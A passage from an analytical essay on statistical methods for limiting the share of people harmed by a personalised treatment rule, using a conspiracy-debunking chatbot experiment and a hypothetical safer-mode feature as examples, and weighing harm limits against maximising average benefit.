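| Maximise success within the limit | 605 | 2.47% (0.94) | 25.4% (2.5) |
| Treat as many as possible within the limit | 615 | 2.07% (0.86) | 25.0% (2.3) |
| Treat a random 2.5% | 16 | 0.1% (0.02) | 10.4% (1.8) |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% (1.9) |

The data don't establish Jin and Egami's claim that treating everyone "violates the safety constraint". The 3.92% is an upper bound, so the true harm rate could be zero, and the estimate of that bound is only about 1.3 standard errors above the limit. The 95% interval for the success-maximising rule's bound runs from about 0.6% to 4.3%, so the test can't confirm that this rule complies either, and confidence in it has to come from the mathematical guarantee.

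These estimates are based on very few people. The published percentages and standard errors imply that the 3.92% comes from 13 flagged people, 5 of the 251 in the control group and 8 of the 416 in the treatment group. Under the success-maximising rule, the count falls to 7. The whole improvement is due to six people who talked with the chatbot and ended at 50 or above, although the models had predicted a good chance that they would end below 50.

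Leaving out 62 people to limit harm also lowered the estimated success rate by 2 points, or about 13 successes among 667 people. The success rate subtracts losses from gains, so the chatbot would have helped about 13 more of those 62 people than it harmed. The upper bound on harm fell by the equivalent of about 10 people. On these rough figures, the limit prevented between 0 and 10 harms and gave up between 13 and 23 gains.

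### What a cut-off at 50 counts as harm

Who counts as harmed depends on the definition of success, which here is a final belief below 50. A person who would have ended at 49 without the chatbot but ends at 51 with it counts as harmed. If the chatbot raises someone's belief from 60 to 95, that person doesn't count as harmed unless the belief would otherwise have fallen below 50. A fall from 100 to 55 counts as no change, though most people would call it a success.

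The choice matters more here because Jin and Egami included everyone in the raw dataset, while Costello and colleagues had excluded people whose initial belief was below 50 or who named no conspiracy theory. The 667 test participants are a fifth of the sample, so the total was about 3,335 people, roughly 50% more than the 2,190 believers in the original article.

The extra participants probably explain why 10.0% of the control group "succeeded", compared with 2.4% in the original first study. Someone who starts at 30 and stays there counts as a success without having changed their mind. If Jin and Egami used the 2024 files, their sample may also contain some of the stray rows.

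Their rule mainly treats people with firm beliefs, so being cautious largely meant leaving out people who had little belief to lose. A company might leave them out anyway, since there is no reason to debunk a theory for someone who already doubts it. A better test would include only believers and define failure as a rise in belief of, say, 10 points or more. Kallus also gives bounds for continuous outcomes, which would avoid the need for a cut-off for failure.

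### How policy trees did in the simulations

Simulations can measure harm directly, because the analyst creates both potential outcomes. Jin and Egami simulated randomised experiments with 500 to 2,000 people and set a harm limit of 10%. Two-level policy trees that maximised average success far exceeded the limit, as did a method that relied on the estimated bounds without calibrating them. Conformal policy learning stayed close to the limit without exceeding it.

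This comparison puts the trees at a disadvantage because they had no harm limit to meet. Jin and Egami also paired the potential outcomes in the most harmful way that the success rates allow. With a less harmful pairing, the same trees would have produced the same success rates and harmed fewer people. The simulations therefore show that a policy tree does not protect against harm within its branches, but they do not show how much harm to expect in practice.

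A service can still have a short, readable rule, because the guarantee holds for any ranking that the analyst fixes without using the calibration data. For example, the analyst could grow a tree on the first part of the data, rank its branches, and use the p-values to decide which branches to treat.

### Should a harm limit override the average?

Kallus argues that a change with no average effect "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless'", because it may leave a sizeable group worse off. Gains for others don't compensate that group. Jin and Egami add that an automated rule repeats its decisions at scale, so public trust depends on controlling how often it harms people. A company also bears a different responsibility for someone its chatbot misled than for someone it never reached.

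The main objection is that a harm limit can make the overall outcome worse. Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud point out in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) that when the outcome is death, a policy based on such limits will generally lead to more deaths. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die without a drug and 60 die with it. The drug might have killed as many as 60 people while saving 100, or killed nobody and saved 40. If patients' traits don't help predict whom the drug will help or harm, a 2.5% limit allows the hospital to treat only about 417 of the 1,000 patients, which saves about 17 lives instead of 40.

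Supporters of the limit reply that who dies matters as well as how many. Sarvet and Stensrud discuss this dispute in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024). Their critics, Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, object to basing decisions on experimental outcomes alone, without asking what would have happened to the same person otherwise. Sarvet and Stensrud answer that the two approaches lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. If so, the choice between them matters only when people disagree about whether causing a loss is worse than failing to prevent one.

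A limit on the share of people harmed also favours whichever option is already in place. Without information on traits, introducing the debunking chatbot could harm up to 10.0% of people, so a 2.5% limit would block a full launch. If the chatbot were already running, removing it would harm between 17.4% and 27.4%, so the same limit would block its removal. The upper bound on harm falls as predictions improve, so a strict limit also gives companies a reason to collect more personal data.

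For the conspiracy chatbot, raising the average is the better goal, because the gains and losses are of the same kind and the rule limiting harm seems to give up more than it protects. A limit makes more sense when the possible harm is much graver than the benefit. Suppose a safer mode led many users to call a helpline but drove a few to attempt suicide. Counting both as changes in help-seeking would ignore how much worse a suicide attempt is. Even then, the service should first measure suicide attempts as a separate outcome and decide how much weight to give them.

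### What changes when people can decline

Conformal policy learning assumes that the experiment randomises the treatment itself. If people can decline, use is no longer random, as *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) points out. Jin and Egami have a version for data without random assignment, but it requires the recorded traits to account for who gets treated. Those traits are unlikely to account for who is willing to let a chatbot challenge their beliefs.

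The simplest solution is to define the invitation as the treatment. The guarantee then holds, and it limits the share of users whom the invitation harms. But the upper bound includes people who would never accept. If the invitation affects people only through their use of the chatbot and there are no defiers, only compliers can be harmed, and the range narrows. *Treatment Effects on Ordinal Outcomes* (2015) derives bounds for compliers under these assumptions and shows that using people's traits can tighten them further.

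In the safer-mode example, suppose that 25% of both compliers and never-takers would seek help without the mode.

| Possible harm from the invitation | Group A | Group B | All users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignoring who used the mode | 0 to 25% | 12% to 25% | 2.4% to 25% |
| Counting harm only among compliers | 0 to 7.5% | 12% to 15% | 2.4% to 9% |

In Group A, 30% of invited users switch the mode on, and it can deter only the quarter of them who would otherwise have sought help, or at most 7.5% of invited users (0.3 × 25%). The narrower range is wrong if the invitation itself does harm, for instance by frightening people who never switch the mode on.

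Making the mode compulsory brings back the uncertainty about people who would decline it. *Manipulating a Continuous Instrumental Variable in an Observational Study of Premature Babies* (2024) shows that the range of possible average effects widens in proportion to the share of people who don't comply. The same problem affects the harm rate. In Group A, the 70% who declined could add up to 17.5 points of harm, which raises the upper bound from 7.5% to 25%. A service with a strict harm limit would therefore have to keep the mode voluntary, or first run a trial with people who had declined the mode but were willing to try it.
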